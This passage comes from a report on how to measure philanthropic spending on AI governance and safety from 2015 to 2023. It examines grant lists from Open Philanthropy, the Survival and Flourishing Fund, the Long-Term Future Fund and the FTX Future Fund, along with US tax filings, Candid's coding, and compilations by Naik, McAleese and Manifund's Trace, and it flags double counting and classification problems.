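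The effect on the early years is very large because the field was so small. Early in 2017, before the OpenAI grant, Farquhar forecast that the whole field of AI safety would spend $10.5 million that year, including $2.14 million on AI strategy. The low figure for the governance part of this one grant is also $10.5 million. Even spread evenly over the grant's three years, the governance part comes to between $3.5 million and $9 million a year (own arithmetic), which is more than Farquhar forecast for all AI strategy work.

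Open Philanthropy's other early grants, to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, AI Impacts in 2016 and the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017, come to at most $1.14 million for governance under the formula. The low figure for OpenAI is about nine times as large (own arithmetic). Any chart of 2015 to 2018 that includes the OpenAI grant in full will have a steep peak in 2017, and a reader could easily mistake one funder's decision about one laboratory for a surge of interest in governance across philanthropy. The early series is therefore best presented both with and without OpenAI.

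Muehlhauser cited the OpenAI grant as one that might support both governance and technical work on alignment. But general support also paid for research that only made AI more capable, which belongs in neither category. Under the middle estimate, $11.25 million is left after governance (own arithmetic), and counting all of that as technical safety would overstate safety spending.

Good Ventures has also published the same $30 million grant on its own website. A researcher who combined the two lists without checking for duplicates would overstate spending by $30 million, in a field that spent less than $7 million in 2016.

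### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The other funders' lists are smaller and have different fields, which makes it awkward to merge them.

| What an entry gives | Open Philanthropy | Long-Term Future Fund | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Organisation | Person or organisation | Organisation, plus the charity that receives the money |
| Time | Award date | Funding date | Funding round |
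| Purpose | Title, usually with a summary page | Short project summary | Mostly "General support" |
| Subject | Focus area | None below the fund itself | None |
| Donor | No separate field | The fund | Named donor |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund" because a changing group of assessors recommends grants, which the donors then pay for. It started in 2019 with about $2 million that Tallinn had given to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity. Its list therefore doesn't cover Tallinn's giving from 2015 to 2018, and it may not include all of his giving in later years. Trace, a public compilation of grants run by the charitable funding platform Manifund, treats Tallinn's own donations as a separate source from the fund's list.

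The column for the receiving charity is useful because many small projects are not legal entities. Open Philanthropy, for example, paid its 2018 grant to AI Impacts through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Someone who saw only the institute's name could think the grant supported its technical work rather than AI Impacts' strategy research.

The amounts in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists are recommendations. In its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the fund warned that some grants might not happen if they proved difficult for Tallinn to complete, and that others might be added later. That round came after 2023, but the fund's earlier lists also contain recommendations. Their total is therefore closer to the amount awarded than to the amount paid, and some of the awards may never have taken effect.

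The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table for its late 2023 rounds includes Tallinn's grants through a parallel programme called Lightspeed Grants, so a researcher who adds Lightspeed's separate list will count that money twice. The table's other three columns of money show grants from the Future of Life Institute, Tallinn's grants through the fund, and his grants through the fund's associated corporation. The fund and Lightspeed had different assessors but similar applicants, and Tallinn was the largest donor to both. Lightspeed set its amounts first, and the fund took them into account to avoid giving any applicant too much. The fund printed them beside its own so that readers could see the overall totals.

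Most entries list "General support" as their purpose, so the recipient is often the only clue to the subject. In January 2023 the fund recommended $269,000 for Holtman Systems Research, according to Longterm Wiki. In later rounds the fund supported it jointly with the AI Standards Lab, which suggests work on technical standards for AI. Writing a standard is governance, but working out what a safe system must do to meet it may be technical research. If placed in the middle band, the grant would add between $94,000 and $242,000 to the governance total (own arithmetic).

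In July 2023, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, received a general grant of $189,000. The record doesn't show how much of it, if any, was for work on AI. Placing the grant in the bottom band would give a range from nothing to $66,000 (own arithmetic), but it would belong in the top band if the think tank used it all for its AI team.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

EA Funds publishes the grants from its four funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund, in one *Grants Database*, which lists 1,591 grants between 2017 and 2025. Visitors can download the full list or filter it by fund, date, recipient and size, but not by subject. The Long-Term Future Fund covers biosecurity as well as AI, so finding its AI governance grants means reading hundreds of short summaries.

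The fund's managers used to write payout reports with their reasons for each grant, until EA Funds decided that writing them took too much of the managers' time and delayed publication. *EA Funds has a public grants database* announced the replacement, a database that gives only the fund, a project summary, the recipient and the amount. For the years that have reports, a researcher should read both the reports and the database, because a manager's reasons can show whether a project was about policy or machine learning.

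Some grants are missing from the public records. In a report on grants up to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the fund had paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants. Fifty-two recipients, whose grants totaled $1.41 million, had asked that their grants not be reported publicly. That is 16% of the grants and about 12% of the money (own arithmetic). The fund had recommended $13.0 million in grants, $0.84 million more than it had paid out.

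EA Funds' report *May 2021* (2021) mentions anonymous grants and explains that the fund could also refer applicants to private donors who needed no public report. Money given through such a referral would appear in the recipient's budget but not in any funder's list.

The fund once advertised on its website a grant for "public and expert surveys on AI governance and forecasting", according to a copy in Longterm Wiki. Surveys are research, so this grant is easier to classify than a general grant to a think tank, but the inclusion of forecasting complicates the count. Asking people which rules they would support for AI companies is governance research, but asking experts when machines will be able to do a certain job is forecasting, even though policymakers may want the answer. Dividing the grant fairly between the two would require seeing the questionnaire.

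These problems have limited consequences because the grants are small. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which accompanied the Long-Term Future Fund's closure in 2026, the latter had made more than 820 grants since 2017 worth just under $35 million, an average of less than $43,000 each (own arithmetic). The range for the OpenAI grant alone is $16.5 million wide, almost half of what the Long-Term Future Fund gave to all subjects. A researcher with limited time should therefore start with the large mixed grants.

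### The FTX Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute

The FTX Future Fund's list covers only 2022 and survives as an archived copy of the fund's website, which Manifund uses as the source for its compilation. An archived page does not change after it is saved, so a grant that was promised but not paid before the exchange collapsed can look the same as a completed payment. The archived figures therefore record announced awards, and an estimate of spending needs confirmation from the recipients, even those that clearly worked on governance.

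Manifund draws on two sources for the Future of Life Institute's grants after 2015, the institute's own grant list and its Form 990. The institute is also listed as a donor in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table for late 2023, so one grant could appear in three places, perhaps with a different date in each. The institute also received money from Open Philanthropy, which renewed its support in 2016, 2017 and 2018. Muehlhauser put all three renewals in the bottom band. If the institute passed any of that money on, the same dollars would appear in both funders' lists.

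That table also includes 80,000 Hours, and a gift to it from the institute through such a round would be hard to classify. The charity's advice helps some people into AI policy and others into technical research or jobs unrelated to AI. Muehlhauser put the governance share of three grants to 80,000 Hours at under 35%. Using the same band for another donor's gift is reasonable if it was for general support, but would be wrong if the donor had paid only for advice on policy careers. Even a gift restricted to policy careers would have supported people on their way into governance, and little or none of it would have paid for governance research.

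## Tax filings and Candid's grant data

A US funder that publishes no grant list must still report its grants on a public tax return, which is Form 990-PF for private foundations and Form 990 for public charities. These returns often describe a grant's purpose in only two or three words, which makes AI governance work hard to find.

### One payment, from the foundation to the database

The largest grant in Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for the year to 30 June 2023 is $17,890,000 to Georgetown University. The form lists the university's name, address and tax status (a public charity), and the grant's purpose and amount. The purpose is given only as "Center for Security and Emerging Technology" (CSET), and nothing in the entry mentions AI.

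The form has no column for dates. It lists the grant as paid during the year, so Georgetown received the money sometime between 1 July 2022 and 30 June 2023. Inside Philanthropy's *AI Is Suddenly Everywhere, but Philanthropy Has Been Involved for Years* (2023) puts the grant that created CSET at $55 million. The $17.89 million may be an instalment of that award or of a later one, but nothing in the row links it to either. Repeated rows are also hard to interpret without dates. The Federation of American Scientists appears twice with the same purpose and the same $204,119, which could be two instalments or a copying mistake.

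At the front of the form, the column for the foundation's books shows $369.4 million in grants for the year, while the cash column shows $320.9 million. Nearly all of the difference is a $46.9 million rise in the amount the foundation still owed to recipients (own arithmetic). The cash column is the right one for estimating payments.

Research that a foundation buys under contract isn't in the grant schedule. That year Good Ventures paid Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, $690,000 for "project consulting". The payment is visible only because the form also names the five highest-paid contractors, but the subject of the consulting is unknown.

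Filings take a long time to appear. A foundation has four and a half months after its year ends to file, and six more if it asks for an extension, as Good Ventures did. Cause IQ, a commercial service that tracks non-profits, recorded the Georgetown grant on 26 August 2024, between 14 and 26 months after the payment (own arithmetic). Candid uses the same returns, so its delay is probably similar for any grant the funder doesn't report to it directly.

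For a count that ends in December 2023, Good Ventures' financial year is a bigger problem than the delay. Its return for the year to June 2024 combines payments from the second half of 2023 with those from the first half of 2024, and nobody can separate them without payment dates. That return was still the newest on ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page in January 2026.

The year given for the Georgetown payment varies by source. The form is for tax year 2022, and ProPublica lists it under 2023. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation* page, which imports the filing, lists the grant under 2024 and places Georgetown in Massachusetts.

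### How Candid classifies a grant

The IRS, the US tax authority, classifies organisations by their mission. It lists Good Ventures under private independent foundations, a category that doesn't help in finding AI grants. The Urban Institute's *National Taxonomy of Exempt Entities (NTEE) Codes* explains that Candid's Philanthropy Classification System covers both non-profits and individual grants.

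The system describes a grant by its subject, population served, organisation type, transaction type and support strategy. Subject codes describe an organisation's core activities, and Candid's *Get started with Taxonomy API* gives elementary education and clean water supply as examples. Support strategies include general support, programme support and advocacy, according to Candid's *Open for comment*. A Candid record of the Georgetown payment would therefore combine the facts from the tax return with codes that Candid added.

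None of the codes that Candid has announced matches AI governance. Candid had no code for AI until November 2024 and would have recorded AI work only as "Computer science", as Griñó explained in *Candid updates its taxonomy with community input* (2024). That label suits machine learning research much better than a legal study of AI regulation, so a search by the old code probably misses more governance work than technical safety work. The new "Artificial intelligence" code is an improvement, but it groups AI policy with alignment research and medical uses of AI. Combining it with the advocacy strategy would mostly find attempts to influence policy, not research.

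When Candid introduced the new codes, it also updated its older records. For each new code, staff wrote a keyword search to find grants that should have it. They then trained a program to predict codes from text, tested at least five versions, and applied the chosen one to records that earlier software had coded. Candid then had about 30 million transactions. Grants from 2015 can therefore have the AI code, but Griñó warned that users might notice shifts in the coding. Two counts of the same years could differ because one was made before the update. GuideStar and Foundation Directory, two of Candid's older products, kept the previous codes.

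Automatic coding depends on the text the funder supplied. Candid also codes organisations' mission statements by machine, which may help with a small institute that works only on AI but is unlikely to help with Georgetown, whose mission statement covers the whole university. Candid's *AI tools for good* reports that an early version of the software showed signs of social bias when it predicted codes from grant descriptions.

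Candid's sources may also change. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reported that in February 2026 Candid laid off about a fifth of its staff and said it would focus on collecting data beyond what the federal government provides. Collecting more data directly from funders could give Candid fuller descriptions of new grants, though probably not of those from 2015 to 2023.

### What a keyword search finds and misses

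Instead of using subject codes, researchers can search grant descriptions. This produces false positives, many of them because AI can be either a tool or a subject of charitable work, a distinction that Campos and Schiff draw. For example, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a technology funder, lists a $500,000 grant to expand "AI-enabled emergency dispatch". A search for "AI" would find this grant, although it funds the running of ambulances and similar services, not research on how to govern AI.

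The following test applies a broad definition of AI governance, which includes training and advice, to five descriptions from the Good Ventures filing.

| Recipient and stated purpose | Amount | AI governance? | Search for "artificial intelligence" | Search for that phrase or "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of British Columbia: research on artificial intelligence alignment | $100,375 | No | False positive | False positive |
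| Brookings Institution: fellowships for artificial intelligence experts | $92,000 | Yes | Found | Found |
| Center for a New American Security: AI policy and governance | $1,533,869 | Yes | False negative | Found |
| Centre for Effective Altruism: workshop on compute governance | $50,532 | Yes | False negative | False negative |
| Georgetown University: Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $17,890,000 | Yes | False negative | False negative |

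Searching for the full phrase produces one false positive and three false negatives. Adding "AI" as a separate word reduces the false negatives to two. The two searches do much worse by value, finding 0.5% and 8.3% of the governance money in the table (own arithmetic), because both miss Georgetown.

These classifications are partly judgement. Brookings is a policy think tank, so its fellowships probably concern governance. If the fellows did technical work instead, the first search would have found no governance work. The table also doesn't show how much of the money paid for research.

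The filing spells out "artificial intelligence" for only two grants to organisations, those to Brookings and British Columbia. A researcher therefore also has to search for "AI" as a whole word. Searching for the letters alone would also match "air", and Good Ventures made many grants for air quality in India. Adding "governance" would find the workshop, but also $100,000 for a solar geoengineering governance initiative.

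The workshop grant shows how one list can identify a grant in another. Open Philanthropy's database lists it, for the same amount, and the $19,200 for a research assistant as grants to GovAI. The tax return lists both under the Centre for Effective Altruism, presumably because that charity received the money on GovAI's behalf. Neither row mentions GovAI, and the smaller grant's purpose is given only as "research assistant", so a reader would need both lists to recognise it as AI governance.

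General grants are a bigger problem. Nineteen rows list only "general support" as their purpose. They total about $74 million, or 23% of the cash that Good Ventures paid in grants that year (own arithmetic). Four of them, totalling $26.7 million, went to the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that works on many subjects. That is more than the Georgetown grant, and a search by purpose would miss all of it, while a search for RAND by name would include the full amount.

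Some grant descriptions are ambiguous even on a careful reading. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received $6.0 million for research on "AI and computing trends and impacts", which might inform policy without being about governance. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank, received $100,961 to study talent flows and the semiconductor industry. This work may well be AI governance research, since advanced AI depends on specialised chips, but a search for AI keywords would miss it.

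A better search starts with the names of groups known to work on AI governance, including their parent universities and sponsoring charities. The researcher can then search by keyword for unfamiliar recipients and read each result. This method would find Georgetown, but it would still miss an unknown group whose grant description is vague.

### A parallel in federal grants

In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) measured how much information short descriptions of funding leave out compared with long descriptions of the same funding. They collected 40,514 notices from US federal agencies inviting grant applications between 2009 and 2024, excluding defence and intelligence agencies. They searched the full notices for 13 terms, including "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "foundation model", and found at least one term in 633 of them.

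A reading of the search results left 407 relevant notices. More than a third of the results were false positives (own arithmetic), such as notices that mentioned machine learning only in a standard appendix. Only 68 of the relevant notices, or 17%, had an AI term in the short summary on the government's grants website.

The actual spending records were also incomplete. Bateyko and Levy searched for AI terms in 31,508 transactions from fiscal year 2024, under 55 programme listings connected with their notices. For 19 of the listings, about a third, no transaction contained an AI term. One housing programme had paid for security cameras that some local officials used for facial recognition, but neither the cameras nor facial recognition appeared in its spending records.

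These percentages can't be applied directly to foundations. Most of the notices concerned developing or using AI, not governing it, and they invited applications rather than recording awards. As the authors point out, a recipient may also have used no AI, in which case the spending record correctly omitted it. But the purpose line on Form 990-PF is at least as short as many of these records, so it probably omits AI work that did take place, as they do.

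The study also shows that search terms suited to one kind of document can fail on another. Its 13 terms include "AI model" and "generative AI" but not "AI" alone, so they would find no more of the five Good Ventures grants than "artificial intelligence" would. A federal notice of many pages has room to spell out "artificial intelligence" somewhere, but a tax return often doesn't.

Bateyko and Levy add that companies that process federal grant data can link and categorise records but cannot fill in missing information. The same applies to Candid when a tax return is its only source for a grant.

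### Published totals that use Candid data

*AIMS Philanthropy Project* (2021) comes closest to a published total from Candid data. Herzog, Naik and Khan searched GuideStar, Candid's database of non-profits, for artificial intelligence, machine learning and data science, and selected 188 organisations. Those that reported a budget spent at least $121.46 million a year, including $89.63 million at organisations focused on AI.

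This total adds up budgets rather than grants, so it can include government money and fees. It covers a single year of spending rather than 2015 to 2023, and the database had no budget for many of the organisations. The total doesn't separate governance from other AI work. No published total appears to isolate AI governance grants in Candid's data.

The same report gives a much larger figure of $2.58 billion for philanthropy in AI, machine learning and data science. This total adds the annual budgets from GuideStar to several years of grants from Open Philanthropy and the Rockefeller Foundation, a set of Google awards, and gifts reported in the *Chronicle of Philanthropy*. The gifts reported in the *Chronicle* account for $2.22 billion, or 86% of the total (own calculation).

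One of the largest items in that part is $300 million from the Knight Foundation to support local journalism. Even if some of this money involved AI, counting all of it overstates AI philanthropy, and little of it can have paid for AI governance research. The search total can't serve as an upper limit on governance spending either, because the search would miss governance grants whose descriptions lacked the keywords.

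Herzog and colleagues got a more useful result from Open Philanthropy's own database. Grants in the AI risk focus area totaled $128.01 million, and a keyword search of the other areas, with some manual checking, found another $38.96 million. Some of that additional money funded the use of data science in fields such as land use and animal welfare, but the result still confirms that filtering by focus area misses some AI grants.

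Press surveys from 2023 don't provide a documented total for this spending. Inside Philanthropy listed major funders and their gifts without adding them up. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) put commitments to ethical AI at "hundreds of millions" of dollars, but gave no search terms or period for that figure.

### Money that the donor's legal form hides

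Some wealthy donors give through a limited liability company (LLC), which doesn't have to file Form 990-PF. The best-known example is the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which the web page *Longtermist Funders* describes as a philanthropic LLC. Grants from an LLC become public only if it or the recipient announces them, or if the money passes through a foundation that files its own return. Announcements are a weaker source than filings. For Macroscopic Ventures, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* had to use a job advertisement that mentioned plans to give $100 million in a year.

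A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The charity lists these grants on its own Form 990 and doesn't have to name the donor behind each one. In 2023, for example, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $1,455,200 to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* reproduces the tax data, which lists the grant's purpose only as "Sciences".

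According to Herzog and colleagues, Open Philanthropy's grants typically went through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The Good Ventures return is therefore an incomplete record of Open Philanthropy's grants, and the missing ones may appear in the community foundation's return with no sign of where the money came from.

Gifts from individuals are even harder to trace, because personal tax returns are private. When individuals give to their own foundation, the money appears in its filing. Good Ventures, for example, reported $1.91 billion in contributions in the year to June 2023. A gift made directly to a research charity is included only in the total contributions on that charity's public Form 990. Inside Philanthropy reports that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, gave $2.3 million for a chair at the University of Toronto to study the effects of AI on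 humanity. If he gave it personally, no foundation's tax return would show it.

Charities with revenue below $50,000 can file a short electronic notice instead of a full return, according to ProPublica, whose database omits these notices. A new AI governance group could therefore spend its first grants without publishing any accounts.

Universities receive money centrally, often under a formal name that few people would think to search for. Good Ventures paid Oxford as "Chancellor Masters and Scholars of the University of Oxford" and spelled Harvard's legal name two ways in its return. A researcher can still identify the work if the grant's stated purpose names a centre, as with CSET. But two Stanford grants of $110,264 each are described only as "postdoctoral research", which could be in any subject.

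Large gifts to universities raise the same difficulty on a bigger scale. The investor Stephen Schwarzman gave Oxford $188 million for a humanities centre that includes an Institute for Ethics in AI, according to Inside Philanthropy. Part of the gift should count as AI governance spending, but only Oxford's internal budget could show the institute's share.

Foundations based outside the United States generally don't file with the IRS. US returns include American grants to recipients abroad, such as the one to the Berlin think tank, but not grants from British or German foundations to the same think tank.

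### UK and European records

In the United Kingdom, the best substitute is 360Giving, a charity that maintains a common format for grant data and a search engine for the grants published in it. Each record includes a description and an award date, so these grants are easier to assign to a year than those listed on Form 990-PF. Publication is voluntary, so funders that don't take part are missing. The Charity Commission's register for England and Wales has annual accounts for all but the smallest charities, and a foundation's accounts often name its larger grants.

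Europe has no equivalent of Form 990-PF. Organisations that lobby the European Union's institutions have to describe their funding in its Transparency Register, which can reveal the main donors to a think tank in Brussels or Berlin. The European Commission also publishes the recipients of its own grants, which helps a researcher subtract public money from an institute's budget.

International statistics cover only part of philanthropy. The OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* list $203.4 million in development funding from Good Ventures in 2024, a figure that excludes its ordinary grants for AI research. For most European foundations, researchers have to read annual reports one at a time, and some of these foundations fund AI work under other programme names.

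## Totals compiled by researchers and volunteers

Quoted figures for AI safety philanthropy often come from compilations that merge grant lists, tax filings and guesses. Farquhar's 2017 count of research budgets was an early example. Later compilers started from grants instead. The main ones are Vipul Naik, who runs the Donations List Website, Stephen McAleese, who wrote an overview of AI safety funding, and Manifund, which built the database Trace. They wanted to track donors or AI safety as a whole, so anyone who needs a figure for governance has to extract it from their data.

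### The Donations List Website

Vipul Naik has been developing the Donations List Website since January 2017. Issa Rice, a paid contributor, supplied the first batch of data. The site lists donations that interest Naik and are either public or shared with the donor's agreement. Rice writes in *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback* that it covers mostly individuals in the effective altruism and rationality communities, plus some private foundations. The foundations include Gates, Hewlett, Ford and Good Ventures (which Naik groups with Open Philanthropy).

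A typical record lists the donor, recipient, amount, cause area and source, with notes. One record is for a $350,000 grant from the Gates Foundation to an organisation called Ark for work on international education from April 2017 to April 2018. Naik's table counts the whole sum in 2017, which is close to the award basis.

The cause areas are the main problem in calculating a total. Rice acknowledges that he and Naik assigned them ad hoc, so the same cause can appear under different names, and a filter for one name misses the records under another. They also updated donors' records on what Rice calls a somewhat arbitrary schedule. For the Gates Foundation, they entered only the grants that a computer could process easily.

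Naik warns that the data is "preliminary and has not been completely vetted and normalized", and asks anyone who links to the site to include the warning. When Rice wrote, the two of them planned to launch by the end of 2019. A later notice on the site gave July 2024 as the end of the first round of development. Manifund was still repeating the warning in August 2026, at Naik's request.

The site is better for looking up a single donor or recipient. Rice used it to look for money that went from Open Philanthropy to MIRI through other organisations. In such a search, the user can check each record against its source, which isn't possible with only a total. Other projects have also reused the records. *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season*, which ranks charities by the donors who trust them, used Naik's data as a major source alongside the lists of Open Philanthropy and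 other funders.

### What McAleese counted

Stephen McAleese published his overview on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 and last updated it in January 2025. He ran a short program on the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and several other funds and put the results in a spreadsheet. He counted work on reducing the risks of very advanced AI, especially existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future.

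McAleese left out fairness, privacy, disinformation, ethics and effects on jobs. When a reader asked about this, he replied that work on these problems is highly valuable but that he expected them to be less neglected because they are more visible. His totals therefore do not measure philanthropic spending on AI ethics, including the part that concerns governance.

| Funder | AI safety grants in total | In 2023 | Median grant | Average grant |
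|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $336m | $46m | $257,000 | $1.67m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $53m | $30m | $100,000 | $274,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $10m | $4.3m | $25,000 | not given |
| FTX Future Fund | $20m or $32m | closed in 2022 | not given | not given |

All the amounts are approximate. For 2023 they add up to about $80 million (own arithmetic).

The years covered by the $336 million are unclear. McAleese wrote that Open Philanthropy had given this sum since its founding in 2017, but his chart of its grants runs from 2015 to 2023. The January 2025 update added figures for 2024, but apparently not to every paragraph, since the text still describes the Long-Term Future Fund's 2024 spending as a plan. The total probably ends in 2023. Campos and Schiff's figure of $330 million by 2023 is within 2% of it, but both probably come from the same grant list, so the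 agreement supports little beyond the arithmetic.

McAleese had to estimate what share of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants concerned AI. He put it at about half of the $20 million the fund had given since 2017, and at two-thirds of the $6.67 million it gave in 2023. The latter would be $4.4 million, slightly more than the $4.3 million he reported. The choice of share affects the estimate more than the rounding does. Using half for 2023 would lower the estimate of the fund's AI safety grants that year to $3.3 million (own arithmetic).

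His figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund includes Lightspeed Grants. A compiler who lists Lightspeed separately would report a lower 2023 total for the fund, and both figures could be correct.

McAleese gives two figures for the FTX Future Fund, covering different periods: about $20 million from February to June 2022, and about $32 million from February to August, which he estimated from the fund's grant database. He left out grants made after 1 August because the bankruptcy process could require recipients to return later payments. If both figures are right, the fund gave $12 million in little more than July, three times its earlier monthly average of $4 million (own arithmetic). That is possible, but the two figures seem at least as likely to come from different sources or use different definitions of AI safety.

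His chart includes cryptocurrency donations of about $15 million to MIRI and $25 million to the Future of Life Institute under "Other", but leaves out the $665 million in cryptocurrency that the institute received in 2021. That donation is almost twice the total he counted for Open Philanthropy. Leaving it out makes sense in a count of research grants, because the institute still had to decide what to do with the money.

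### The estimates outside the chart

McAleese also estimated contributions from companies, universities and small donors. Some people add these sums to the grant totals, although most of this money is not philanthropic. For companies, he multiplied the number of safety researchers by their salary, then doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. His estimate for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a smaller AI company, was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

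The multiplier of 2 comes from the tax returns of two non-profits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, a technical safety group. Using 1.6 or 3.3 instead would change the result to about $26 million or $53 million (own arithmetic), so varying this assumption alone covers most of the stated range.

The university estimate is much weaker. McAleese's best guess was $1 million a year, with a range of $220,000 to $64 million. The upper limit is about 290 times the lower one (own arithmetic) because it includes researchers who have no connection with the AI safety community but whose work on subjects such as robustness may help with safety. For 2023 he added $10 million from a programme of the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. That sum is partly philanthropic, because Open Philanthropy paid for $5 million of the programme's $20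 million over two years.

He based his estimate for small donors on Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity and donated $22.7 million in 2021. He assumed that about 10% of this went to charities concerned with the long-term future, and a little under half of that 10% to AI safety, which gives about $1 million.

### Governance inside McAleese's totals

McAleese treats governance as a part of AI safety. He names GovAI, CSET and Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI development, as groups that work on "non-technical" areas such as governance. He lists GovAI among the recipients of Survival and Flourishing Fund grants, and cites a $6.9 million grant to Epoch as an example of Open Philanthropy's grants in 2023. He gives no subtotal for such groups, and he could not have taken one from Open Philanthropy's records, which use a single focus area.

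An earlier version of McAleese's spreadsheet shows how much the missing split matters. A reader checking McAleese's moving averages posted the yearly amounts in a comment.

| Year | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.19m |
| 2016 | $6.56m |
| 2017 | $43.22m |
| 2018 | $4.28m |
| 2019 | $63.83m |
| 2020 | $19.63m |
| 2021 | $90.76m |
| 2022 | $118.72m |
| 2023 | $30.87m |
| Sum (own arithmetic) | $379.06m |

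The comment doesn't identify the funders. The 2015 amount exactly matches Open Philanthropy's contribution to the Future of Life Institute's grant programme. But the total is larger than the $336 million McAleese later reported for Open Philanthropy, so the later years may include other funds. The 2023 amount must cover only part of the year, since it is well below the $46 million he later reported for Open Philanthropy alone.

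Two grants explain the peaks in 2017 and 2019. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is 69% of the 2017 total. The $55 million grant that created CSET would be 86% of the 2019 total of $63.8 million, which would be hard to reach without it. Together, the two grants make up 61% of the total for 2015 to 2020. All three percentages were calculated for this report.

CSET is a policy research centre, and Muehlhauser classified between 35% and 90% of the OpenAI grant as governance. The yearly amounts therefore greatly overstate technical safety spending in 2019, when everything except CSET came to about $8.8 million (own arithmetic). The total fell by more than two-thirds in 2020, when there was no grant as large as CSET's. A governance series from the same data would fall even more steeply, though CSET could spend its grant over several years.

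### The same grants in two compilations

Farquhar's count and McAleese's early spreadsheet overlap for three years.

| Year | Farquhar, spending by research groups | McAleese, grants awarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $3.28m | $1.19m |
| 2016 | $6.56m | $6.56m |
| 2017 | $10.5m (forecast) | $43.22m |

Farquhar's and McAleese's totals for 2016 match to the nearest $10,000 by coincidence. Farquhar included $1.60 million for company teams, which McAleese left out of his chart. Farquhar also tried to count money in the year groups spent it, while McAleese counted each grant in full in the year it was awarded. Because the two totals measure different things, the match doesn't confirm either one.

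McAleese's entire total for 2015 is $1,186,000. Farquhar's schedule for the Future of Life Institute's grants would put none of that money in 2015, $0.44 million in 2016, $0.37 million in 2017 and $0.38 million in later years (own arithmetic).

Farquhar's total for 2015 is still higher because he included groups that Open Philanthropy did not fund that year. This version of McAleese's yearly amounts omits Elon Musk's $10 million donation, although McAleese mentions it elsewhere in the overview. For 2017, McAleese's total is higher, mainly because Farquhar made his forecast before the OpenAI grant. Without that grant, McAleese's total would be $13.2 million (own arithmetic), close to Farquhar's forecast.

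Copying can also make compilations agree. Longterm Wiki matches McAleese on the $336 million total, the $46 million for 2023, and the 12% share of Open Philanthropy's giving. However, the wiki dates the total from 2014 and describes it as money for "AI safety research and governance". It also uses the name Coefficient Giving for Open Philanthropy, so a reader could think the total runs up to late 2025. McAleese's figure is at least a year older and probably stops in 2023.

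### Trace

Manifund released Trace, the largest of these databases, in 2026. According to *Announcing Trace*, it covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2003, with more than 4,500 grants, 700 funders and 1,800 recipients. McAleese gives the same figure for Open Philanthropy's donations to all causes, including animal welfare and global health, but the match is a coincidence.

Manifund uses software to collect most of Trace's data from funders' websites. The sources, which Manifund last updated between 24 and 28 August 2026, include Coefficient Giving, EA Funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, tax filings, announcements by recipients, and Naik's site. An Open Philanthropy grant could enter Trace by four or five routes, so the total depends on how well the software identifies duplicate entries.

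Trace includes many grants outside AI safety because Manifund copied whole lists, but the developers tried to be comprehensive only for AI safety. Its sources include the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body whose grants don't belong in a philanthropic total.

The announcement doesn't divide the $2.8 billion by year or between governance and technical safety. Much of the money must have been granted after 2023, because Coefficient Giving's public lists show about $400 million in AI grants for 2025 alone. But anyone can download the grant data and filter it by date and cause area.

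Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause tags and that some may be wrong. For funders that don't report their donations, its staff entered their best guesses, which they considered more useful than blanks, and marked them as estimates. Users can therefore remove these entries and see how much the total changes. They can't do this with a figure such as McAleese's $32 million for companies, because the entire amount is a guess.

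### Ten grants with a governance label

A project's cause label can only be as accurate as the description it is based on. Ten projects labeled "AI governance" on Manifund's funding platform illustrate the difficulty. Eight are from a list on Manifund's *Remmelt Ellen* page. The other two, for $100,000 and $39,000, are in Longterm Wiki's *General support for SaferAI* and *Funding for AI safety comms strategy & career transition support*.

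| Purpose, shortened | AI governance? | Governance research? |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's technical and governance research and education | Partly | Partly |
| Past work on communications strategy, and a career change | Unclear | No |
| Chief executive and policy lead for a charity promoting EU AI policy careers | Yes | No |
| Pilot study of expert judgement and deliberative democracy in ranking risks | Probably | Probably |
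| A year's funding for three people on projects that support AI safety | Unclear | Unclear |
| Two or three new employees | Unclear | Unclear |
| Brain-computer interfaces, cryptography and "safe multipolar AI" | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| University tuition for technical research that would help governance | Partly | Partly |
| Better management of global catastrophic risks in Spanish-speaking countries | Partly | Unclear |
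| Four months' salary and initial expenses | Unclear | Unclear |

These judgements use only the short descriptions. Two of the ten grants are clearly or probably for AI governance, and only one is probably for governance research alone. Four descriptions give too little information to decide whether the work is governance. The label may well be right in most of those four cases, since whoever chose it may have known the applicant.

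The ten projects are a convenience sample from one platform, and some probably date from after 2023, so they can't be used to estimate Trace's error rate. Trace's tags are also separate from the platform's labels. But a program that tags "two or three new employees" has to rely on the recipient's name or on outside information, as a human reader would. The $39,000 grant has three labels (AI governance, Long-Term Future Fund and global catastrophic risks), so if a compiler counts the full amount under each one, the subtotals will add up to more than was given.

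### Where to spend the effort of checking

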